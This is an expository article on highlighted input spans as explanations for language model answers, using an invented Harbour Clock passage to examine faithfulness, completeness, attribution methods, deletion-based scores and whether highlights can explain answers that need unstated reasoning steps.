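# Highlighted input spans as explanations for answers that need unstated reasoning

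## What are highlighted spans, and which tasks leave steps unstated?

A highlight is an explanation of a language model's answer that consists only of parts of the input. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can, for example, answer a question about a passage. The highlight marks the words, phrases or sentences that the model is supposed to have relied on. If the model classifies a film review as negative, the highlight might be "the plot makes no sense". Many researchers call highlights "extractive rationales", and the usual term in fact-checking is "evidence".

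Highlights are quick to read, and they cannot introduce invented facts because every word in them comes from the input. For the same reason, they cannot show what the input leaves unstated, such as a piece of general knowledge, a connection between two sentences, or a calculation. Many questions depend on these unstated steps. How much can a highlight explain about the answers to such questions?

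### The Harbour Clock

An invented example, small enough to take apart completely, will serve throughout.

> Passage: The Harbour Clock was written by Ana Reis. Ana Reis was born in Porto. Jon Berg was born in Oslo.
>
> Question: In which country was the author of The Harbour Clock born?
>
> Answer: Portugal.

The natural highlight is the first two sentences, because the passage no longer supports the answer if either is removed. The sentence about Jon Berg has no bearing on the answer. The highlight omits the fact that Porto is in Portugal. It also omits the step of connecting the two sentences through Ana Reis, by taking the person who wrote the book to be the person born in Porto.

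*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a highlight as a binary mask. For an input *x* with *n* units, the highlight *h* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and the highlighted text *h* ⊙ *x* keeps only the units marked 1. If the units are the sentences of the passage, the highlight above is (1, 1, 0). None of the eight possible masks over the three sentences can produce "Porto is in Portugal", because a mask can only keep or drop text. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call a highlight an incomplete description of how the model reached its decision.

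They also prefer "highlight" to the older "rationale", on the ground that "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind the selection.

### Three things to ask of an explanation

The two standard criteria for explanations are faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two, and gave an example of the harm this could do. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

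They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the computation it describes loses something, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They suggested, without testing it, that a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for some question-answering task.

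A third property, completeness, matters for questions like the one about the Harbour Clock. A justification is complete if the answer follows from its statements with no further fact needed. For the Harbour Clock, a complete justification would contain the first two sentences of the passage, the statement that both concern the same Ana Reis, and the statement that Porto is in Portugal. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing this kind of justification with faithfulness, because a correct argument for an answer exists independently of how any model arrived at it.

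In the Harbour Clock example, a justification for the answer can differ greatly from an account of how the model reached it. Suppose a model never uses the sentence about Porto and answers "Portugal" because Reis looks like a Portuguese surname. The complete justification is still correct, and most readers would find it convincing, but it is a false account of this model's reasoning. Highlighting only "Reis" would describe the model more accurately but would do almost nothing to justify the answer.

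A complete explanation doesn't need to state that whoever writes a book is its author, since that is part of what the words mean. It may need to state that Porto is in Portugal, because someone can have perfect English and not know it. The line between the meaning of words and facts about the world is not sharp, and where people have tried to write everything down, the lists have grown quickly. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, describes WorldTree, a project whose explanations of elementary-school science questions took 6.3 separate facts on average.

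Completeness in this sense is also stricter than what researchers usually require of highlights. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three of the usual requirements: a highlight should be compact, it should be sufficient (the marked text alone should lead to the same prediction), and on some accounts it should be comprehensive, including all the evidence and not just enough of it. The Harbour Clock highlight meets all three for a reader or model that already knows where Porto is. Sufficiency depends on such background knowledge, but a complete justification has to work without it.

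### Where highlights came from

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, first collected highlights to train a classifier of film reviews from less data, not to explain a model. Their guidelines asked annotators to justify a positive label by marking "the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie". Annotators did not have to find every such phrase. One author marked an average of between eight and nine phrases per review across 1,800 reviews.

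These marks recorded a person's reasons for a label. The training method made copies of each review with a marked phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less confident in its prediction on the copy than on the original. With this training, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Film reviews suited the format because much of the usable evidence sat in a handful of phrases. In the same experiments, Zaidan and colleagues cut the marked phrases out of the training reviews and trained an ordinary classifier on what remained. It did significantly worse on new reviews. Even so, annotators could disagree about which verdict a phrase supported. Two of them marked overlapping parts of a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", one as support for a positive verdict and the other for a negative one.

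In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to choose the highlights itself. One part of the system selected words from the input, and the other made its prediction from those words alone. Without training on human highlights, the system learned to select short, connected pieces of text that still led to the right rating. Given a beer review with a five-star rating for appearance, it should select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and leave out the remarks about aroma.

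On about a thousand beer reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence by topic, the system selected only 14% of the text for appearance, and 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. For the feel of the beer in the mouth, the figure was 80%. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, summarizes the result as performance similar to that with the full text, mostly using 30% of it or less. But Lei and colleagues wrote that what counts as a rationale can be ambiguous, and they chose two applications where the ambiguity was small.

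*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) built a common test from seven collections of human highlights. It put them into one format and proposed shared ways to score the highlights that models produce. In several of the seven, the task is to find evidence. In one, a model reads a full article about a clinical trial, nearly 4,800 tokens long on average (a token is a word or a piece of one), and must decide whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change some outcome. A sentence reporting the result can be enough to answer. Another asks whether a source text supports or refutes a factual claim.

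In tasks like these, part of the input nearly determines the answer. A reader of a film review needs only knowledge of English to recognize "tedious" as a complaint. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) cites earlier work in which people who saw only the highlight made accurate predictions on some tasks of this type. The paper distinguishes such tasks from "reasoning" tasks, where the answer also requires knowledge or inference that the input lacks, and argues that highlights necessarily fall short for reasoning tasks.

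ERASER contains both types of task. Two of its seven datasets, CoS-E and e-SNLI, are reasoning tasks under Wiegreffe and colleagues' division, with inputs averaging 28 and 16 tokens respectively. Both came with highlights and with explanations in ordinary sentences, but DeYoung and colleagues kept only the highlights because they focused on extracted text. People can agree quite well on which words to mark even when those words do not add up to a justification. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotator agreement was 0.74 on e-SNLI and 0.62 on CoS-E, compared with 0.71 on film reviews.

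### Four kinds of unstated step

An unstated step is a fact, link or operation that the answer needs and the input does not contain. Research on highlights now routinely uses tasks with such steps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, evaluates highlights on several of them. Sun lists several demands of complex reasoning tasks, including relating one part of the input to another, combining supplied evidence with background knowledge, and carrying out several steps of logical inference. Such tasks can also require a model to resolve conflicts between the input and its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.

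When judging highlights, it helps to sort the unstated steps by what is missing. Four kinds cover most cases, and a single question can easily involve more than one.

In the mildest case, the input states the facts but not the link between them. In the Harbour Clock passage, the reader has to connect "written by Ana Reis" with "Ana Reis was born in Porto". Ana Reis is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that leads from one fact to the next. A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires combining two or more facts. The best-known collection of these is *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which contains about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles, together with the sentences that support each answer. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) describes one version of the test, in which a model receives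 ten articles, two containing the supporting sentences and eight included as distractors.

Then there are missing world facts, such as Porto's being in Portugal. Two pairs of datasets supply most of the examples in the literature:

- SNLI consists of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. e-SNLI adds human highlights and written explanations to these pairs, about 569,000 in all.
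- CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, with no passage to consult. CoS-E adds highlights, which can only mark words in the question, and short written explanations.

Wiegreffe and Marasović reproduce an e-SNLI pair labeled as a contradiction. In the first sentence, a race dog runs on "the track", and in the second it runs around "his yard". An annotator can highlight the track and the yard, but they conflict because people do not usually have a race track in their yard, which neither sentence mentions. CoS-E has a question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The correct choice, "have fun", depends on an assumption about meals with friends that the question does not state.

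A third kind of gap is an operation on facts that may all be present. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) quotes a HotpotQA question about whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. A highlight can mark both starting dates, but the reader still has to compare them. Similarly, if the Harbour Clock passage gave Reis's birth year and the book's publication year, the reader would have to subtract one from the other to find her age at publication.

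Tasks that involve negation, or judging that something does not follow, also leave steps unstated. Wiegreffe and colleagues show an e-SNLI pair in which the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child on a swing, and the second calls them a mother and daughter. The correct label is neutral, because a woman with a child need not be the child's mother. For neutral pairs, the e-SNLI rules let annotators mark words only in the second sentence, so they could not mark "woman" and "child" in the first, even though the judgement depends on comparing those words with "mother" and "daughter".

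The last kind is the plan for answering the question. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" comes from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 questions whose wording does not reveal the steps needed to answer them. Crowdworkers supplied those steps, with highlights attached. Here the steps are to find out when Aristotle lived, find out when laptops appeared, and check whether the two periods overlap. The magazine question contains the word "first", so a reader knows to look for dates and compare them, but the Aristotle question doesn't mention time. A reader has to work out that dates are what to look up before they can pick out the few relevant facts about Aristotle.

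Which steps are unstated depends on the input as well as the question. If the Harbour Clock passage included the sentence "Porto is a city in Portugal", a highlight could cover the missing fact, but the reader would still have to combine it with the other two. If the question were asked without the passage, every fact would be missing. In the Aristotle example, a passage giving all the dates would supply the facts, but the reader would still have to work out why dates matter.

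## How are highlights produced and scored?

Human highlights record people's reasons, so a highlight meant to explain a model has to come from a procedure tied to that model. An attribution method scores how much each input token influenced an answer that a trained model has already given. A select-then-predict model chooses a highlight first, then answers from the highlighted text alone.

### Attribution methods

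The simplest attribution method is token ablation: delete one token, run the model again, and see how far its confidence falls. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives its answer *y* on input *x*, then

> score(*i*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without token *i*)

Suppose a model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.90 on the full Harbour Clock passage and 0.30 when "Porto" is deleted. "Porto" then scores 0.60. If deleting "Oslo" leaves the probability at 0.90, "Oslo" scores zero. The method uses only the model's probabilities, but it requires one extra run per token.

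Deleting one span at a time can miss information that the input repeats. If the passage mentioned Porto twice, deleting either mention might change nothing, and both would score zero. Other methods therefore delete tokens or passages in many combinations. One of them, ContextCite, hides different sets of passages from the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results, so that each passage gets one weight. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite with three other current methods.

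Integrated gradients works on the numbers inside the model. A language model turns each token into a vector, and a gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, describe the method as adding up gradients along a straight path from an empty baseline, usually all zeros, to the real input. For output *F*, input *x* and baseline *b*:

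> score(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*

A token's score is the sum of this quantity over the elements of its vector. To see why the path matters, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 or 0 depending on whether each of two mentions of Porto is present, and let the output be *x*₁ + *x*₂ with a ceiling of 1. When both mentions are present, the sum is well past the ceiling, so the gradient for each is zero. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises for the first half and then stays flat, so each mention scores 0.5. Token ablation would give both mentions a score of zero.

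Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, builds up its representation of a text in layers, and in each layer it mixes information from different positions. The weight on token *i* is

> *λ*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *q* is a vector for the position doing the reading, *k*ᵢ is a vector for the token it reads from, and *d* is the length of these vectors. The weights add up to 1, so they look like shares of importance. But by the later layers, the vector at the position of "Porto" already contains information from the words around it. A large weight on that position is therefore not the same as a large weight on the word. DeYoung and colleagues gave this mixing as the likely reason why attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully.

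Newer methods adapt these ideas to models that write their answers one token at a time. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce Grad-ELLM, which weights each token's contribution through attention by the gradient of the next output token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, report that two of their gradient-based variants significantly beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces the answer token back through the layers to the input. It reports that every competing method tested got sharply worse on film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment. In all three papers, the developers tested their own methods by masking or removing tokens, so the results are only as reliable as that kind of test.

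An attribution method scores each token, and the usual way to turn these scores into a highlight is to keep the *k* highest-scoring tokens. DeYoung and colleagues set *k* to the average length of the human highlights for each dataset. This is convenient for comparison, but a model may rely on more or fewer words than a person would mark.

Picking top tokens can also produce scattered words. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, point out that the meaning of "good" depends on whether "not" came before it. Their method, MaRC, optimizes a mask over all the words at once, giving each a value between 0 (blanked out) and 1 (kept). It adjusts these values until the kept text strongly indicates the predicted class and the remaining text does not. A penalty discourages keeping too much, and the values of neighbouring words influence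 each other, which favours connected phrases.

One can also prompt a language model to mark the important spans. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) tested such prompts on openly available models. At best, 30% of the marked spans matched the reference exactly, and average overlap reached roughly 70%. The model generates these highlights as further output, and nothing in the procedure ties them to the computation behind an answer.

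### Select-then-predict models

Select-then-predict models share the two-part design of Lei and colleagues' beer-review system: a selector reads the whole input and outputs a mask, and a predictor sees only the text that the mask keeps. Jacovi and Goldberg write the combined model as

> *m*(*x*) = *m*ₚ(*m*ₛ(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

with *m*ₛ for the selector and *m*ₚ for the predictor. On the Harbour Clock passage, the selector would read all three sentences and output (1, 1, 0). The predictor would then answer the question from two sentences, without ever seeing the one about Jon Berg.

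Lei and colleagues trained the selector and the predictor together. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), the selector gives each word a probability of belonging to the highlight, and the predictor receives words drawn at random according to those probabilities. The predictor learns to give the right label from the drawn words, and the selector learns to pick words that help it do so. Ordinary gradient training can't smoothly adjust the yes-or-no choice to keep or drop a word, so Lei and colleagues used a reinforcement learning technique that tries out highlights and makes the successful ones more likely.

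This joint training is fragile. When DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt the system and trained it without human highlights, its selections degenerated on two of their datasets, CoS-E and the reading-comprehension set MultiRC, and had no overlap with what people had marked. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls the underlying problem a "chicken and egg" dilemma, because the selector can't learn which words are useful until the predictor can use them, and the predictor can't learn much from useless words. The paper's remedy is to train a small model on the highlights of a larger one, though even the larger one is a version of BERT, which is modest by current standards.

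Jain and colleagues (2020) avoided the dilemma by training the parts of their system, FRESH, separately. They first labeled which words belong in the highlight, using token scores of the kind that attribution methods produce. A selector learned to reproduce those labels, and an independent predictor then learned the task from the extracted text alone.

Researchers called these models faithful by construction because the predictor provably sees only the highlighted text. DeYoung and colleagues therefore ran no faithfulness tests on such models and reported only how well the highlights agreed with human ones. But the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole input, so it can work out the answer first and pass it on through its choice of highlights.

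Answering from a highlight can also reduce accuracy. In experiments on e-SNLI by DeYoung and colleagues, a BERT model that read the whole input reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.960. Their separately trained pair of BERT models reached 0.733, and the jointly trained system reached 0.917 when trained with human highlights. The systems also differed in other ways, so the restriction to highlighted text may account for only part of the gap.

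### The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

Attribution methods come with no such guarantee, since the model used the full input. To test their highlights, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores based on deletion. Write *r* for the highlighted text, *x* \ *r* for the input with the highlight removed, and *p* for the model's probability for the answer it originally gave:

> sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r*)
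>
> comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* \ *r*)

A good highlight has a low sufficiency score, because the model stays confident when it sees nothing else. It has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence without it. (Some later papers flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.) Take the two-sentence highlight for the Harbour Clock, with invented probabilities:

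| Text given with the question | Probability of "Portugal" |
| --- | --- |
| Full passage | 0.90 |
| First two sentences only | 0.88 |
| Sentence about Jon Berg only | 0.05 |

The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, both close to ideal. In all three runs, the model could use its knowledge that Porto is in Portugal, so neither score tests that step. A model that guessed from the surname Reis could also produce these three probabilities, since both highlighted sentences contain the name. Telling the two models apart would require narrower highlights.

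Since the scores depend on the length of the highlight, DeYoung and colleagues also average them over several lengths: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For comprehensiveness, with *r*ₖ as the highlight at the *k*-th length and *B* as the set of five lengths, the average is

> (1 / (|*B*| + 1)) × Σₖ [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* \ *r*ₖ)], for *k* from 0 to |*B*|

The sufficiency average has the same form, with *p*(*r*ₖ) in place of *p*(*x* \ *r*ₖ). Researchers call these averages AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

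The chosen lengths suit long documents better than short ones. The Harbour Clock passage has twenty words, so 5% is one word and 50% is ten. The natural highlight has fourteen, so the average would not include it. Something similar may have happened on e-SNLI, whose inputs are shorter still. In tests by DeYoung and colleagues, LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the results of many perturbed inputs, had an average sufficiency score of 0.093 on film reviews but 0.389 on e-SNLI. An e-SNLI answer depends on comparing two sentences, and the top 20% of the input is about three tokens, which leaves little room for the relevant words from both.

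### Agreement with people, and usefulness to them

Plausibility measures how closely a model's highlight matches one that people marked. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, so DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of tokens two spans share by the total number they cover together, and count a match if the result is above 0.5. Suppose a person marks the first two Harbour Clock sentences as one span of fourteen words, and a method marks only the six words "Ana Reis was born in Porto". The overlap is 6/14, or 0.43, so the spans don't match. A more lenient measure compares individual tokens. Everything the method marked is right (precision 1), but it found only 43% of what the person marked (recall 0.43), which gives a combined F1 score of 0.60. For methods that output token scores instead of a fixed highlight, AUPRC measures whether the tokens people marked rank near the top.

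Highlights can agree closely with those chosen by people even when the highlighted words hardly affect the model's output. On the clinical-trial articles, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights agreed with human highlights with an AUPRC of 0.506, compared with 0.014 for random scores. But their comprehensiveness score was −0.002, meaning that removing the top-ranked tokens did not, on average, lower the model's confidence. That model performed poorly on its task, with an F1 score of 0.429. The film-review model performed well on its task, and its attention weights also agreed with people better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280) while scoring lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187).

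Neither kind of score measures whether a highlight is of any use to the person reading it. Sun treats utility as a separate quality, which depends on what the user is trying to achieve. One way to measure it is simulatability, meaning how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. An experimenter has observers guess the model's answers with and without the explanation, and takes the difference in accuracy:

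> simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose observers must guess the model's answer when the passage is changed to say that Reis was born in Lima. Observers who saw only "Porto" highlighted will probably expect the answer to change to "Peru", while those who saw only "Reis" highlighted might expect it to stay "Portugal". If the model works from surnames, only the highlight on "Reis" helps them guess correctly.

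### Mutilated inputs

Deleting words creates text unlike the model's training data. For example, the Harbour Clock passage might become "The Harbour was by Ana". If confidence in "Portugal" then falls, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be behaving erratically on broken text. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued that this usual statement of the objection is too weak. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned. In the authors' view, removing the words clearly causes the fall for a given trained model, but the size of the fall depends on things nobody meant to measure. Their example is a classifier trained only on single words and tested by replacing each word with a blank symbol. Because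 the symbol never appeared in training, the classifier's response to it depends more on its settings and random starting values than on anything it learned from data.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far these scores can be manipulated. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was intact, a highlight on its own, or a text with its highlight removed. Intact texts went to the original model. For the other two kinds, the system output whatever confidence would give the best score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score of attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for intact reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen highlights reached 0.65, more than the 0.38 LIME scored without manipulation. A model's behaviour on altered text can differ from its behaviour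 on real text, even if nobody designed the model to game the score.

Hase and colleagues made masked inputs resemble the training data by adding a randomly masked copy of each training example, which kept its label and between 5% and 50% of its tokens. The resulting models handled masked inputs much better and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average across six datasets. This is probably the most direct fix, but it has to happen during training, so someone studying a finished commercial model can't use it, and a retrained copy would be a different model.

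A softer form of deletion needs no retraining. Zhao and Aletras blank out random elements of each token's vector, in proportion to the token's attribution score. To check whether this improved the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, they counted how often each score ranked a real attribution above a random one for the same input. The share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Both gains are from a low base, since chance would give 0.5.

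The softer scores also introduced a bias. A token's score sets how much of it is kept, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, so that all methods keep the same expected share of the input. Squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, gives 0.64 and 0.16, which cuts the average share kept from 0.6 to 0.4. After this correction, Grad-ELLM did well on comprehensiveness in tests with Llama and Mistral models, but no method dominated on sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it does not make the altered inputs more natural.

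*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) replaces words with fluent text written by another model. The paper reports that results were consistent across different text generators, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. It describes this consistency as especially important for models used off the shelf. But a replacement adds information as well as removing it. If "Lima" replaces "Porto", confidence in "Portugal" may fall because the model has lost evidence for Portugal or because it has gained evidence for Peru.

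### Scores from different models

One model can get a higher comprehensiveness score than another without being easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two models simple enough for the true explanation to be known. Each model outputs a weighted sum of four features, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The weights are perfectly faithful attributions for both models. But when the features are removed one by one, starting with the most important, the average fall in output is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second concentrates its weight on fewer features.

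Scores also depend on how a model combines its evidence. Edin and colleagues built one model that needed both features in each pair and another that needed only one. The best sufficiency score that any ordering could achieve was 0.65 for the first model and 0.325 for the second. Questions with unstated links tend to resemble the first case, because they need several pieces of evidence together. The sentence about Porto is of little use without the one that names the author, so a short highlight that keeps only one of them can score badly even if the ranking behind it is right.

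In trained models, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable score on short restaurant and business reviews was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They proposed rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

> normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the lowest value is zero for both models, a raw score of 0.25 becomes 0.83 for the first and 0.31 for the second. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, or about 479 million orders for twelve words. An approximate search took around a minute for a hundred-token input with BERT, though one news dataset needed a search 200 times as wide as the others.

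Normalization often changed which models looked most faithful but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a single model. It therefore largely solves the problem of comparing models, at least for the BERT-like models and GPT-2 that Edin and colleagues tested. A researcher who only wants to choose a method for one model usually doesn't need it. The rescaled scores still come from masked text, so the out-of-distribution problem remains.

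### No answer key

Except in toy models, nobody has an independent record of what a model relied on, so a bad score may be the fault of the highlight or of the test. A good score can be just as hard to interpret, because many attribution methods delete words and measure how the output changes, as the tests do. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the highlights with the best scores. Their search method beat the second-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. It was also the only method in the comparison, which included LIME and integrated gradients, that consistently outperformed random search. It is therefore the best of these methods for finding high-scoring highlights, but whether those highlights are also the most faithful depends on whether the test is right.

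The most promising fix is to construct cases where the source of the answer is known. Trinh and colleagues trained models on some documents and withheld others, and found that attribution scores became unreliable when a passage repeated information the model had already learned in training. Researchers can check scores against these known sources, but only for facts they have controlled. This failure can affect any method based on deletion. If a model had learned about Ana Reis in training, it could answer "Portugal" with the whole passage deleted, so the sentence about Porto would score close to zero even though it supports the answer.

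## Can a highlight be faithful when a needed step is not in the input?

No highlight on the Harbour Clock passage can include the fact that Porto is in Portugal. People draw three different complaints from an omission like this, and often run them together:

- The highlight is incomplete, because the answer does not follow from the marked text without further facts.
- The highlight is insufficient, because the model cannot reach its answer from the marked text alone.
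- The highlight is unfaithful, because it misreports what the model relied on.

Establishing that a highlight is incomplete doesn't require running a model. Whether it is insufficient depends on how a particular model responds to the highlighted text, and whether it is unfaithful depends on what that model did with the full input.

The two-sentence highlight is incomplete, but it is sufficient for a model that has learned where Porto is. If the model used both sentences, the highlight is also faithful, because it accurately marks what the model relied on in the passage. An insufficient highlight can also be accurate. For example, if a model needs both sentences, highlighting only "Porto" is insufficient, but the model did rely on that word.

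### Two routes to Portugal

Two models could both answer "Portugal". A link-following model finds the author, then her birthplace, and recalls which country it is in. A first-place model takes the first place named in the passage and recalls its country, ignoring who wrote what.

| Text given with the question | Link-following model | First-place model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full passage | Portugal | Portugal |
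| First two sentences only | Portugal | Portugal |
| Sentence about Jon Berg only | No clear answer | Norway |
| Full passage, with Jon Berg as the author | Norway | Portugal |

If the two models give "Portugal" the same probabilities in the first three rows, the two-sentence highlight has the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for both. Changing the author to Jon Berg distinguishes the models, because only the link-following model changes its answer.

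The highlight accurately shows what the link-following model used. It is too broad for the first-place model, which would have given the same answer whoever wrote the book. But the highlight omits the same recalled fact in both cases, so the omission can't explain why it is faithful to one model and not the other.

A finer highlight would help. Deleting "Porto" changes the first-place model's answer and deleting the author's name does not, so token ablation would highlight only "Porto". For the link-following model, deleting either one changes the answer. But a highlight on "Porto" still can't show that the word mattered because it came first, and no highlight for either model can contain the fact they both recalled.

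Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, describe a similar difficulty with images. A model could tell zebras from salmon by anatomy (stripes or gills) or by habitat (savanna or river), and its output would not reveal which. They divide an explanation into evidence (information taken from the model) and an interpretation (a hypothesis about the role that evidence played). In these terms, the mask (1, 1, 0) is evidence, and "The model found the author and then her birthplace" is an interpretation that is true of the link-following model but false of the first-place model.

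### What the case against highlights rests on

Wiegreffe and colleagues claim that highlights "necessarily fall short" on reasoning tasks, so free text must fill the gap. Their claim rests on examples. They observed that in the hamburger question from CoS-E, the highlighted words lack at least one reasoning step needed to justify the answer "have fun". That is a good argument that the highlight is incomplete, but it doesn't show that a model would fail if it saw only the highlight, or that the highlight misrepresents what a model relied on.

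Their experiments tested free-text explanations by training versions of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, which is small by current standards. One version received the explanation without the question, though on CoS-E it also received the answer choices. Another received both the explanation and the question. Both versions were trained and tested with human-written explanations, so poor machine-written ones could not distort the comparison.

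| Dataset | Accuracy from the explanation (%) | With the question added (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 98.72 | 1.05 |
| CoS-E v1.0 (three choices) | 84.84 | 90.42 | 5.58 |
| CoS-E v1.11 (five choices) | 68.63 | 80.84 | 12.21 |

If the explanations had been sufficient, adding the question should have made little difference. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the gain on e-SNLI was small because its annotators had instructions to write self-contained explanations. The CoS-E annotators wrote theirs to go with a question. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a reasonable reply to the hamburger question, but a model without the question has to work out what it is about. CoS-E version 1.11 also has noisier annotations, which may account for some of its larger gain.

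The experiment shows that sufficiency is a poor requirement to impose on every explanation. It included no highlights, so it can't show that they do worse than free text. It even weakens one argument against highlights, because the human explanations could include any missing fact, yet on CoS-E they still weren't sufficient without the question.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also built a free-text version of a select-then-predict model, in which one T5 model wrote an explanation from the question and another answered from the explanation. On CoS-E v1.0, this pair was right 53.47% of the time, compared with 69.16% for a T5 model that only answered the question and 64.84% for one that produced an answer and an explanation together. On e-SNLI, the three systems were within two points of each other in accuracy.

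They suggest that the result on CoS-E was poor because the model had not been trained to predict answers. A model that writes the explanation first must already have implicitly predicted the answer it explains. A selector that chooses highlights faces a similar problem when it can't tell which words matter until it has worked out the answer.

### Direct tests of highlights

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, compared highlights and free text on the same questions. They created CoS-E by showing annotators the correct answer to each question, then having them mark words and write explanations. They gave BERT various combinations of this material during both training and testing. With three choices per question, guessing would be right a third of the time.

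| What BERT received along with the answer choices | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Question | 63.8 |
| Highlighted words | 53.0 |
| Question and highlighted words | 70.0 |
| Free-text explanation | 84.5 |
| Question and free-text explanation | 89.8 |

The highlighted words made up about 35% of a question on average. BERT did worse with only these words than with the whole question, so they were not fully sufficient for this model. But it kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, so the highlights were still useful without the missing commonsense knowledge.

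Free text did far better than either. Rajani and colleagues concluded that it gave the model information, beyond pointing it to the useful parts of the question. Some of that information was the answer itself, which 58% of the explanations contained. When they used only explanations that shared no word with any answer choice, accuracy was 67.6%. That is above the 63.8% for the question alone, which suggests that the explanations supplied some useful knowledge, but below the 70.0% for the question with highlights.

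This comparison is imperfect because only 23% of the explanations met the restriction, so the model had much less to learn from, and the questions they belonged to may have been unusual. Rajani and colleagues also did not report how well highlights did on that subset. Even so, we can't treat the 20-point advantage of free text over highlights as a measure of how much unstated reasoning the free text supplied.

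People who saw only the free text chose the right answer 52% of the time. BERT, trained on thousands of explanations, reached 84.5%. It may have learned cues that people did not look for, such as which answer choice shares words with the explanation.

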